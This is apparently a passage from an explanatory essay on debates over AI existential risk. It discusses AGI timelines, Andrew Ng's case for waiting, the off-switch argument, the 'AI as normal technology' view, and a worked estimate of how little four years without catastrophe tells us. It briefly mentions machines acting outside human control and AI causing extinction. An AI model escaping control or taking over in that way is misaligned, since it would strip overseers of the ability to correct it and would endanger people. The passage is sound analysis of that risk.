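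Some arguments against worrying did depend on AGI being far off. Andrew Ng's case for waiting, for example, rested partly on the danger being remote, and that reason is much weaker if AGI may be only years away. People also have less reason to count on having decades to develop safeguards, so faster progress can reasonably raise the second number in the multiplication as well as the first. But the arguments that people will always be able to switch a machine off, or that engineers need not give it goals of its own, do not depend on when AGI arrives.

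Other sceptics doubt that new AI abilities will change the world quickly. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, Arvind Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) restated their view that AI's effects will spread gradually, as electricity's did, because people and institutions take time to adopt a technology. They warned readers not to treat a disappointing new model as support for this view, and by the same reasoning an impressive one does not refute it. Economic data and evidence of machines acting outside human control would be better tests of it than another mathematical proof.

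The absence of a catastrophe so far is only weak evidence against those who feared one. Suppose one person thought in late 2022 that AI had a 10% chance of causing extinction within ten years, spread evenly over the decade, and another thought the chance was 0.1%. The first would have given humanity about a 96% chance of surviving the next four years, and the second nearly 100%. Four years without extinction therefore favour the second estimate by only about 1.04 to 1, and by even less if the first person expected the danger to come from machines that nobody had yet built.
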